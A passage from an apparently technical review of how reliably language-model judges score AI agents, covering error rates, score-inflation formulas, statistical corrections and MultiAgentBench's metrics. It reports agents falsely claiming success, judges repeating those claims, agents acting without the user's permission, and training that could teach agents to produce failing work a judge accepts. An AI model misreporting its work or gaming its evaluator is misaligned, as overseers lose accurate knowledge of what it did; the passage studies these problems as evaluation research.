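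For long rubrics, false rejections are the bigger problem when a task counts as solved only if the work meets every criterion. The median rubric in BankerVerifierBench has 104 criteria. If Gandalf wrongly rejects 6.8% of met criteria, again independently, flawless work has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 104 "met" verdicts. Errors on the same task are probably related, which would raise this chance, but a single pass-or-fail result from such a rubric would still give little information about the work. These errors affect the share of criteria met less, because false acceptances and false rejections partly offset each other.

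Gandalf's false acceptances and false rejections offset each other almost exactly. Per pass, it accepted about 115 unmet criteria and rejected about 111 met ones, for a total of about 226 wrong verdicts. Yet it marked 66.4% of the criteria as met, compared with the experts' 66.3%. An evaluator who compared only these two percentages would conclude that Gandalf made hardly any mistakes.

### What makes a judge stricter

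Gandalf accepts a file of written guidance. In this test, the guidance covered banking conventions and how to inspect the files but gave no answers to particular tasks. Dücker and colleagues ran the judge with and without this guidance, and with and without the environment's data tools.

| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| With data tools | F1 0.877 | F1 0.881 |
| Without data tools | F1 0.873 | F1 0.877 |

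The differences in F1 are too small to distinguish from chance, but the guidance raised the share of "unmet" verdicts by 2.2 percentage points, increased recall by 0.024 and lowered precision by 0.030. The confidence intervals for these changes exclude zero. On 2,464 criteria, this amounts to about 54 more rejections, about 20 of them correct and 34 wrong. The gain in recall and the loss in precision nearly cancel out in F1, but an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances might still prefer to use the guidance.

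One likely reason neither addition raised F1 is that the judge already had most of the information. The agents had copied the market data they retrieved into the workspace, and many criteria include the expected value. Guidance may help more when a criterion requires only that the accounts follow the usual conventions.

Changing the model behind Gandalf had a much larger effect on strictness. The rates below again follow from the published counts.

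| Model | F1 | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected | Share marked as met (experts: 66.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% | 56.4% |

The F1 scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol are statistically indistinguishable, yet the same work would score ten points lower with GPT-6.1-Sol as the judge. GPT-5.4 has the highest F1 of the three, but the share of criteria it marks as met is about five points too low. Gemini 3 Flash gets the average right but accepts three times as many unmet criteria as GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash would therefore be the better choice for measuring an average score, and GPT-5.4 for finding the faulty parts of a document.

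Judges can also underrate work. In these results, Gandalf does so with GPT-5.4 or GPT-6.1-Sol, because its false rejections outnumber its false acceptances.

The number of criteria per session mattered less. F1 was 0.858 when Gandalf judged 64 criteria at a time and 0.880 when it judged 16. Groups smaller than 16 cost much more without raising F1 further. The banking test covers one attempt at each of 24 tasks by agents that are no longer among the strongest, so a judge's error rates could differ on better work.

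### Judges of web agents

An agent in a web browser often leaves no document to inspect, so a judge has to infer from the pages and the agent's actions whether the task succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks, including shopping, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs, and in a sample of them a second labeller agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

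None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, which here is the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are correct. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, reached 69.8%, and the least precise reached 52.5%.

The 30% is the share of the best judge's approvals that were wrong, not the share of failing runs it approved. On WebArena, one of the five task sets, the experts counted 38% of the runs as successful, while the GPT-4o judge passed 49%. Its precision there was 70.2%, so its wrong approvals made up about 14.5% of all runs. Since 62% of the runs had failed, the false acceptance rate was about 24%. The same calculation gives about 20% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images, and 6% on the office tasks of WorkArena++. The judge's precision on WorkArena++ was only 63% because there were few successful runs to approve. It also missed almost half of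 the successes there, so its low false acceptance rate came partly from strictness.

The benchmarks' official scripts made the opposite error, recognising only 55.9% of the successful runs, though their precision was 83.8%. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails, because the script accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

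The next table shows how much the three standards differ on WebArena.

| Agent's model | Success rate, experts | GPT-4o judge | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

All three put Claude first and Llama last, although their scores are far apart. The judge overrated some agents more than others, adding 5 points to Llama's success rate and 19 to Qwen's, which moved Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. Subtracting the judge's average excess of about ten points from every score would not restore the experts' order. The judge, which itself runs on GPT-4o, overrated GPT-4o less than Qwen, so these results show no sign of self-preference.

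Lù and colleagues read the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that it often accepted the agent's account, like the reviewers that gave "echo verdicts" in TeamBench. In one run, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a shop page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then reported success, and the judge repeated the claim.

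The judge made other mistakes because it missed details. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge said the agent had bought it. The judge also passed a run on a map task in which the agent found the travel time the user wanted but then reported that the task was impossible.

In a test with a smaller judge, GPT-4o Mini, a text outline of the final page helped the judge recognise successful runs but barely improved its precision. Without any view of the page, it recognised 73.9% of the successful runs, with 60.7% precision. With the outline, it recognised 86.1%, with 61.5% precision. A screenshot instead of the outline gave the highest precision, 64.5%, so more than a third of the judge's approvals were wrong in all three cases.

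The judges also assessed whether the agent had caused unwanted side effects, such as buying a product nobody asked for. When GPT-4o Mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. A judge that is moderately useful for one question about a run can therefore be almost useless for another.

### Judges that can see the answer

Kim and colleagues' audit of 285 TeamBench runs used three models as outside judges. The models saw the requirements and a summary of the finished files, and they mostly copied the script's verdict until the researchers hid it.

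The script passed 41 of the 285 runs (14.4%). The last three columns below give the judges' results when the script's verdict was hidden from them. These results are partly calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Runs passed, verdict shown | Runs passed, verdict hidden | Passing runs recognised (of 41) | Failing runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 14.0% | 10.9% | about 10 | about 8% |
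| GPT-5.4 Mini | 13.7% | 9.5% | about 10 | about 7% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 14.7% | 53.3% | – | 45% to 62% |

For Haiku 4.5, the calculation works as follows. It passed 31 runs and agreed with the script on 82% of the 285, so the two differed on about 51. If both passed a runs, then

(31 − a) + (41 − a) = 51

which gives a ≈ 10. Haiku 4.5 therefore recognised about a quarter of the passing runs, and about 21 of its 31 approvals were wrong. GPT-5.4 Mini's 83% agreement gives nearly the same result. The published percentages are rounded, but this changes the counts by only about one run. For Gemini-3 Flash, the pass rates alone allow only a range.

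Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini track the script's pass rate reasonably well, as Kim and colleagues write, but not its verdicts on individual runs. A judge that failed every run would agree with the script 86% of the time, more often than either model does. The two judges also didn't agree much with each other. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 27 runs and Haiku 4.5 passed 31, but their pairwise kappa of 0.27 implies that only about ten runs got a pass from both.

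Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were much stricter as outside judges than as reviewers inside teams, while Gemini-3 Flash was lenient in both roles. A developer therefore can't use a model's error rates in one role to predict them in the other.

This copying could mislead anyone who validates a judge or a script. When the three models could see the verdict, they passed almost the same share of runs as the script, and an evaluator could easily have taken this as confirmation that the script was right. Kim and colleagues avoided that mistake by repeating the test, and they use neither version as independent evidence for their scripts. The bankers who labelled BankerVerifierBench judged each criterion independently, so their 92.1% agreement is much better evidence than agreement between judges that had seen the answer.

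### Averaging two judges

Some evaluators average the scores of two judges so that the result depends less on either one. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) does this in Proactivity-Gym, a test of agents that start useful work before the user asks for it. Each of its ten scenarios simulates seven to ten days in the life of a user played by a language model. The judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, rate the quality of the work, and scripts check concrete requirements such as whether the agent retrieved the right calendar entry.

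Averaging scores from several judges reduces the effect of one judge's peculiarities, but the average can still be too high or too low. Gandalf's banking scores from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol average 61.4%, which is five points below the experts' figure and further from it than Gemini 3 Flash's score alone. Averaging can still give a fair ranking if both judges score every system and neither favours some systems over others. If each judge scored only half of the systems, those scored by the stricter judge could end up ten points lower for the same quality of work.

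Averaging the two judges' scores also can't remove leniency that they share. In Proactivity-Gym, the judges rate the user's likely trust in the agent from 1 to 5, scoring aspects such as competence and understandability separately. Another measure records how often the agent acts with the degree of independence the user wants, for example by asking before it changes a calendar. Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time, yet the judges gave it 4.60 for competence and 4.72 for understandability. Oh and colleagues conclude that the judges overlook unauthorised actions when the work is good.

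In a study that supports this, 30 people read accounts of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week and rated their trust in it. When the agent stopped following the user's wishes about asking first, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though the agent's results were correct. In one account, a language student wants to confirm every calendar entry. The agent asks before booking a review session on day 2, but on day 4 it adds one without asking and reports this afterwards.

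The evidence suggests that the judges are lenient, but it is weaker than a comparison with labels. The 30 participants did not rate the same runs as the judges, and an agent can be competent and easy to understand even if it acts without permission. Oh and colleagues point out that the trust ratings follow the scores for task quality (a correlation of 0.70) much more closely than those scores follow the user's wishes about independence (0.34). But the same two judges gave the trust ratings and part of the quality scores, so if they were generous to a run overall, both would rise, whatever they thought of the agent's unauthorised actions.

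## How does false acceptance inflate a score, and can the score be corrected?

If TeamBench's reviewers had scored their own teams, they would have reported a 61.8% success rate, compared with the 28.2% measured by the script. An evaluator can correct such a score with a sample of human-labelled runs, provided they come from the same teams. Using error rates measured on other teams can make the corrected score less accurate than the raw one.

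### The over-credit formula

Let p be the base rate, f the false acceptance rate and m the false rejection rate. A judge approves the share 1 − m of the good work and the share f of the failing work, so it reports a pass rate of

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The over-credit is the difference between this figure and the base rate:

q − p = f(1 − p) − mp

In TeamBench's role-mixing experiment, the reviewers made 384 false acceptances and 20 false rejections in the 1,083 runs with a verdict. The net 364 extra passes raised the pass rate by 33.6 percentage points, to 61.8%, and only 42.6% of the reviewers' approvals were correct. If a missing verdict counts as a fail, the reviewers' pass rate for all 2,025 runs is 33.0%, still almost double the script's 17.5%.

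The over-credit depends on how good the teams are. The next table keeps the pooled error rates fixed (f = 49.4%, m = 6.6%) and varies the base rate.

| True success rate | Judged success rate | Over-credit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.4% | +49.4 |
| 10% | 53.8% | +43.8 |
| 28.2% | 61.8% | +33.6 |
| 50% | 71.4% | +21.4 |
| 70% | 80.2% | +10.2 |
| 90% | 89.0% | −1.0 |
| 100% | 93.4% | −6.6 |

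Weak teams gain most, because they hand in more failing work for the judge to approve. A team that never succeeds would still score 49.4%. The two kinds of error cancel out when f(1 − p) = mp, which gives a break-even point of

p = f / (f + m)

With TeamBench's rates, this threshold is 0.88, and a team that succeeds more often than that gets a score that is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same threshold.

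The break-even point also explains why Gandalf, the judge of bankers' documents, got the average almost exactly right. Its break-even point is 67% (f = 13.8%, m = 6.8%), and the agents in that test happened to meet 66.3% of the criteria. With the same error rates, Gandalf's score would be 38% for agents that meet 30% of the criteria and 85% for agents that meet 90%.

### Smaller gaps and reversed rankings

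If a judge has the same error rates for two teams, A and B, the gap between their judged scores is

q_A − q_B = (1 − f − m)(p_A − p_B)

The factor 1 − f − m is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For TeamBench's pooled reviewers it is 0.44, so a true lead of ten points appears as 4.4 points. The order stays the same, but an evaluator needs about five or six times as many runs to tell the smaller gap from chance. Measured progress shrinks by the same factor. If the teams improved from 28% to 60%, their judged score would rise only from 62% to 76%.

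The teams' ranking can change if the judge is more lenient with one team than the other. In this invented example, Team B's agents write confident reports of success, and the judge often accepts them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 30% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 55% |
| False rejection rate | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Good work approved (share of all runs) | 37.4% | 28.0% |
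| Failing work approved (share of all runs) | 18.0% | 38.5% |
| Judged success rate | 55.4% | 66.5% |

Team B is ten points worse but scores 11 points higher. It would overtake Team A at any false acceptance rate above about 39%. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge similarly moved the Qwen agent ahead of the GPT-4o agent.

Self-certified scores are especially easy to distort because each team uses its own reviewer. If TeamBench's three reviewers all judged the same work, with a true success rate of 28.2%, the reported score would be 53% with GPT-5.4 Mini, 71% with Haiku 4.5 and 78% with Gemini-3 Flash, so the team with the least discriminating reviewer would rank first.

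### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows f and m can solve the first formula for the base rate:

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For TeamBench it gives

(0.6177 − 0.4936) / (1 − 0.4936 − 0.0656) = 0.1241 / 0.4408 = 28.2%

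This matches the script's figure, but the match only confirms the algebra, because f and m came from the same runs. In practice, an evaluator estimates f and m on a small set of labelled runs and applies them to a much larger set that only the judge has scored.

The formula divides by 1 − f − m, which magnifies any error in those estimates. For Gemini-3 Flash that divisor is 0.044, so an error of one point in q moves the corrected score by 23 points. Gemini-3 Flash approved 78.9% of the runs it judged, and the script passed 43.2% of them. With the exact false acceptance rate of 77.0%, the correction recovers the script's 43.2%. With an estimate of 75% it gives 61%, and with 79% it gives −4%. An audit of ordinary size cannot measure f precisely enough to tell which of these results is right.

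*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* builds on earlier statistical work to put an interval around the corrected score. With N judged runs, n₀ labelled failing runs and n₁ labelled good ones, the variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² m(1 − m)/n₁] / (1 − f − m)²

More verdicts reduce only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels, and dividing by the square of 1 − f − m enlarges all three. The paper tests the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs for six models, and a random tenth of the votes was used to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models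 of similar strength.

The correction fails if the judge passes everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions and flagged no defects in one batch. No formula could then recover the true defect rate without human labels. The paper also estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This range is only illustrative, because the judge's recall was measured on types of defect and not on individual conversation turns.

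### Prediction-powered inference

A second method doesn't need f and m at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few measurements, for example of protein structures. Applied to a judge, it has three steps:

1. The judge scores all the runs, and the evaluator takes the average.
2. People label a random sample of runs that the judge has also scored. For each run in this sample, the evaluator subtracts the label from the verdict, with a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A false acceptance gives +1, a false rejection −1 and a correct verdict 0.
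3. The evaluator subtracts the average of these errors from the judge's average.

If N is the number of judged runs and n the number of labelled ones, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the verdicts / N)

The method makes no assumption about why or how often the judge errs, and it works for partial scores or ratings from 1 to 5. It assumes that the labelled runs and the other runs come from the same population. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. An evaluator who has adjusted the judge's prompt to match a set of labels therefore needs new labels for the correction.

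Suppose that a judge with roughly TeamBench's error rates passes 61.8% of 2,000 runs. Experts label a separate random sample of 200 runs from the same teams, with these invented results:

| | Good | Failing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 52 | 71 | 123 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 73 | 77 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The average error is (71 − 4)/200 = 33.5 points, so the corrected score is 61.8 − 33.5 = 28.3%. The variance of the errors is 75/200 − 0.335² = 0.263, and that of the verdicts is 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.236. The margin is therefore

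1.96 × √(0.263/200 + 0.236/2,000) = 7.4 points

The next table compares this result with other ways of using the same data. The intervals leave out small-sample adjustments.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score without correction | 61.8% | 59.7% to 63.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 28.7% | 13.8% to 43.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 28.3% | 20.9% to 35.7% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 28.0% | 21.8% to 34.2% |
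| Prediction-powered inference with a weight | 28.1% | 22.4% to 33.8% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval but is wrong by more than 30 points. An evaluator who reports only sampling error would present it as the most precise result.

Prediction-powered inference does slightly worse here than the human labels alone, because this judge's errors vary more than the labels do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

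estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on all runs − judge's average on labelled runs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence. The data determine the best weight, which is 0.34 in this example. The paper reports that the weighted version is "essentially never worse" than either extreme.

The Rogan–Gladen interval is twice as wide as the one from prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when the labelled runs are a random sample of all runs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate always has the larger variance in large samples. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labelled runs only to estimate f and m. It doesn't use the proportion of them that were good, 56 of 200, which is itself an estimate of the base rate.

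### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, 2,000 verdicts narrowed the margin from 6.2 points to 5.7, about as much as 34 more human labels would have. The saving has a ceiling even if verdicts are free. With unlimited verdicts, the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that each label does the work of

1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. For a judge that only passes or fails work,

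r² = (1 − f − m)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

The table applies this to judges from earlier sections, treating their verdicts as independent.

| Judge | 1 − f − m | Value of 100 labels with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash as TeamBench reviewer | 0.04 | 100 labels |
| TeamBench's three reviewers pooled | 0.44 | 120 labels |
| GPT-5.4 Mini as TeamBench reviewer | 0.60 | 133 labels |
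| Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash, banking criteria | 0.79 | 271 labels |
| Gandalf with GPT-5.4, banking criteria | 0.86 | 331 labels |

A judge as good as Gandalf could cut the labelling by more than half. TeamBench's reviewers would hardly reduce it at all.

The savings shrink when the agents are as capable as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed, whatever the method of correction. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. In the table, Gandalf exceeds this limit because it was right on more than 90% of the criteria, while the agents met only 66%. A laboratory that tests its newest model with an older judge shouldn't expect that advantage.

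The Rogan–Gladen correction needs an even better judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction beats using the same labels to estimate the score directly. If a judge is equally accurate on good and failing work, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. At exactly 85%, the correction only matches the direct estimate, and only when the base rate is one half. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the correction does better for base rates between about 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges in the paper reached the range where the correction does better, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark of answers to instructions, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

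### Error rates from another set of teams

The Rogan–Gladen correction can justify its wider intervals because it still works if the base rate changes, as long as f and m stay the same. Suppose an evaluator labels runs from teams that succeed half the time, then corrects the judge's 61.8% for TeamBench's teams. With TeamBench's error rates, the judge's average error on the labelled runs is 21.4 points, so prediction-powered inference gives 40.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 28.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports simulations in which only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased when the base rate differed between the labelled and unlabelled data.

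This makes it tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new team. But f and m describe a judge's behaviour on particular work, and a new team may produce different work. If the true rates for the new team are f′ and m′, the corrected score is wrong by

[(1 − p)(f′ − f) − p(m′ − m)] / (1 − f − m)

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested such reuse on two models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Mistral Large was the judge. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

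| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge without correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

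In biology, the judge's value of 1 − f − m was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting with shared error rates turned Gemma's small lead into an apparent 33-point deficit, much further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model restored the right direction, but its estimate was still about ten points too high. The pattern was the same with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. In mathematics, the judge's quality did not differ measurably between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner when the models were practically tied.

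These were single models answering questions, not teams. The WebArena results give a rough test with agents. If the GPT-4o judge had the same error rates for all four agents, Llama, the weakest, should have gained the most, but it gained the least. The gap between Claude and Llama was also larger in the judged scores (36.5 points) than in the true scores (32.7), although equal error rates can only shrink a gap. Chance could explain that small difference, but it is less likely to explain Qwen's 19-point gain.

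A new kind of task can distort the correction as much as a new team can. Archipelago wrongly rejected half of the met criteria on personal-assistant tasks, compared with a tenth on banking tasks. On the assistant tasks, it judged about 22% of the criteria to be met, when 40% actually were. Correcting that score with the banking error rates would lower it to 12%.

Haiku 4.5 gives an even more extreme result. As an outside judge that could not see the script's verdict, it passed 10.9% of TeamBench runs. Correcting that figure with the 60% false acceptance rate it had as a reviewer gives −123%. An evaluator can at least see from an impossible figure that the error rates don't fit, but Archipelago's 12% looks reasonable and gives no such warning.

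Longer transcripts may also change the error rates, but the direction is hard to predict. A judge may overlook one failed step among hundreds, which raises f, or fail to find the evidence of a success, which raises m. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the more general point that errors can depend on the item, using the example of language models that label rule-breaking posts. If the most-viewed posts are also the hardest to label, a correction based on error rates from a convenient validation set will be wrong. An evaluator who labels only short runs because they are quick to read takes the same risk.

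Published corrections don't always test whether the judge's measured error rates apply to all the data being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct results for 65,704. None of the 164 pairs consisted of two human-written comments, and the paper calls the transfer to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

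### Training and selection against the judge

Training an agent on a judge's approvals can change the judge's error rates. The training rewards failing work that the judge passes as much as it rewards good work, so the agent may learn to produce more of that failing work. Suppose TeamBench's teams went through such training and still succeeded 28.2% of the time, but the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 49.4% to 60%. The judged score would rise from 61.8% to 69.4%. Correcting it with the old error rates would give 45.5%, an apparent gain of 17 points for teams that had not improved.

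Selection can have the same effect without any training. If a team with TeamBench's pooled rates has up to three attempts to get its reviewer's approval, 94.4% of tasks end up approved. Using the single-attempt error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula then estimates that 102% of tasks end with correct work, when only about 40% do. With unlimited retries, every task ends up approved, so the approval rate gives the formula no information about how much of the work is correct, as with the judge that flagged no defects.

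To find such changes, the evaluator needs many fresh labels from the new or retrained team. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − f − m for each model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using the same error rates for both models, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that doing so is safe. With 100 labelled failing runs from each of two teams and false acceptance rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference between those rates is about 14 points. At TeamBench's rates, a difference of that size would shift the corrected score by 23 points.

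An evaluator without enough labels can still report how much the result depends on the assumption. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to vary between parts of the data. A simpler method is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula at the highest and lowest plausible error rates. If f is between 40% and 60% and m is between 0% and 10%, a judged score of 61.8% is compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 44%.

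## Do LLM-scored coordination metrics over-credit teams?

LLM-scored coordination metrics may over-credit teams, but the evidence so far does not show that they do. Kim and colleagues raised the possibility because their AI reviewers approved so much failing work, but they did not rescore any team that an LLM judge had rated. A language model that wrongly marks a milestone as reached can raise a team's score. Over-credit is harder to establish for ratings of communication and planning, because no script can measure how well a team coordinated. In the one game where people checked such ratings, the LLM judge's averages were within 0.04 points of the human averages on a five-point scale.

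### The scores in MultiAgentBench

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the coordination score that Kim and colleagues question. The benchmark tests teams in six scenarios and measures their progress, conduct and results separately. (Zhu, Du and colleagues are not the group that used a checklist to assess ten agent benchmarks.)

The key performance indicator (KPI) measures progress. Each task has a number of milestones. A language model monitors the team's work, decides which milestones the team has reached and records which agents contributed. For N agents and M milestones, with n_j milestones credited to agent j, the score is

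KPI = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N) / (N × M)

The coordination score measures how agents communicate and plan. A judge rates communication and planning from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the two ratings. If the agents exchange no messages, communication gets 0. The main results report the average multiplied by 20, so two ratings of 3 ("adequate") become 60, and two ratings of 1 become 20.

The task score measures the result, and its calculation depends on the scenario.

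| Scenario | What the agents do | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Write a research proposal together | A language model rates innovation, safety and feasibility |
| Bargaining | Two buyers and two sellers negotiate over a product | A language model rates strategy, progress and interaction |
| Coding | Write a program | A five-point rubric for following instructions, running without errors, consistency and quality |
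| Minecraft | Build a structure from a description | Share of blocks with the right type, place and orientation |
| Database | Find out why a database is slow | Share of cases in which one of two guesses is right |
| Werewolf | Villagers try to expose hidden werewolves | Average of the villagers' win rate and the share of daily goals they meet |

The main text describes the last four as rule-based. But the appendix gives a rubric for coding that awards bonus points for "innovative solutions", which a script could hardly assess. So only Minecraft, Database and Werewolf have a task score that clearly follows from fixed rules.

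The coordination score also depends partly on results. The communication judge is given the task, the agents' profiles and relationships, their messages and the results of their work. It must assess whether the agents used those results to make decisions and whether their messages advanced the task. The planning judge must assess whether the plans led to progress, but it is given only the profiles and the planning records. Unless those records include the results, it must infer progress from what the agents planned or claimed.

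### How a false milestone raises the KPI

In an invented example, four agents are building a booking website with five milestones and reach three. The payment page does not work, but the team claims in its summary that it does, so the detector counts that milestone too.

| Milestone | Really reached? | Agents credited by a correct detector | Agents credited by the mistaken detector |
|---|---|---|---|
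| Database | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Search page | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Login | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Payment | No | 0 | 3 |
| Confirmation emails | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 6 | 9 |

The correct KPI is 6 / (4 × 5) = 0.30, but with the false detection it is 9 / 20 = 0.45. One false detection raises the score by half because the KPI counts the agents credited with each milestone, not just the milestones. A team that reached all five milestones with two contributors each would get only 0.50.

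Repeated checks make such errors more likely. If the detector wrongly reports an unreached milestone as reached 10% of the time, five independent checks give a 41% chance of at least one false report. The score stays inflated if the system keeps the first positive result.

The example assumes that M is fixed, but Zhu and colleagues also allow the system to identify milestones during a run. If only the milestones it reports count towards M, the correct KPI in the example is 6 / (4 × 3) = 0.50. A false detection raises the KPI to 0.56 if the system credits three agents with the milestone, but lowers it to 0.44 if the system credits one. The KPI then measures how widely the system shares out credit and is a poor measure of how much of the task the team completed.

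The rule for assigning credit also affects comparisons between teams of different sizes. In the research scenario, the detector is instructed to list only the top two or three contributors to a milestone, so the highest possible KPI for larger teams is 3/N, or 0.60 with five agents and 0.43 with seven. The KPI fell when Zhu and colleagues increased the team from one agent to seven. They attribute this to the difficulty of working together, but part of the decline may come from the formula. The coordination score rose markedly between one and three agents, but a single agent has no other agent to communicate with, so its communication rating would be 0 by definition.

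One of the benchmark's headline results depends on the detector. Zhu and colleagues report that milestone achievement rises by 3% when agents plan by comparing their progress with earlier expectations. They kept this claim in the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2025 but dropped the preprint's statements about the best model and the best team structure. If the 3% means three percentage points and teams miss 40% of their milestones, an increase in the detector's false acceptance rate from 10% to 17.5% would produce the whole gain without any real progress. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the paper gives no error rate for the detector that would rule it out.

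### TeamBench's argument

The argument that Kim and colleagues make has three steps:

1. In the role-mixing experiment, reviewers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the script.
2. Judges that mark milestones or completed tasks are also language models that decide whether work is good enough, so they may make the same error.
3. If they do, their scores credit teams for work that a script would fail.

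Kim and colleagues measured the first step. The second is an inference, and the third depends on it. The researchers therefore write that their result "raises the possibility" of over-credit and that judges "may inherit" the problem. They recommend checking judged scores against scripts or human-audited outcomes.

According to MultiAgentBench's own definitions, its milestone detector feeds only the KPI, and the coordination score comes from separate ratings of communication and planning. Kim and colleagues write that the detector produces the task and coordination scores, but their argument fits the KPI better than the score they name.

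A milestone detector resembles a reviewer in that both decide whether something is finished, and both can make errors that a script or a person could demonstrate. The detector may have less information than TeamBench's reviewers, who could read the finished files. For research tasks, its prompt provides summaries of the current and previous rounds and the current results. If a summary repeats an agent's false claim of success, the detector may be unable to detect the error.

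The coordination judge rates the team's conduct instead of approving or rejecting work as a reviewer does, and it has no list of requirements to compare that conduct with. A rating of 4 for communication may be too generous, but calling it a false acceptance would require first deciding what rating the team deserved. The 49.4% therefore can't be converted into a number of excess points on the coordination score.

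Models that are lenient as reviewers are not reliably lenient as outside judges, even on pass-or-fail decisions. When Kim and colleagues had the same three models judge finished runs without seeing the script's verdict, two passed fewer runs than the script and one passed far more. Outside judges can therefore over-credit teams, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on the judge and the task.

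### Coordination scores compared with task scores

Zhu and colleagues tested five models in all six scenarios, so it is possible to check whether the models with the best coordination scores also got the best results. The next table gives the rank correlations between the two scores, calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores put the models in the same order, and −1 means that they put them in the opposite order.

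| Scenario | Highest task score (its coordination score) | Highest coordination score (its task score) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
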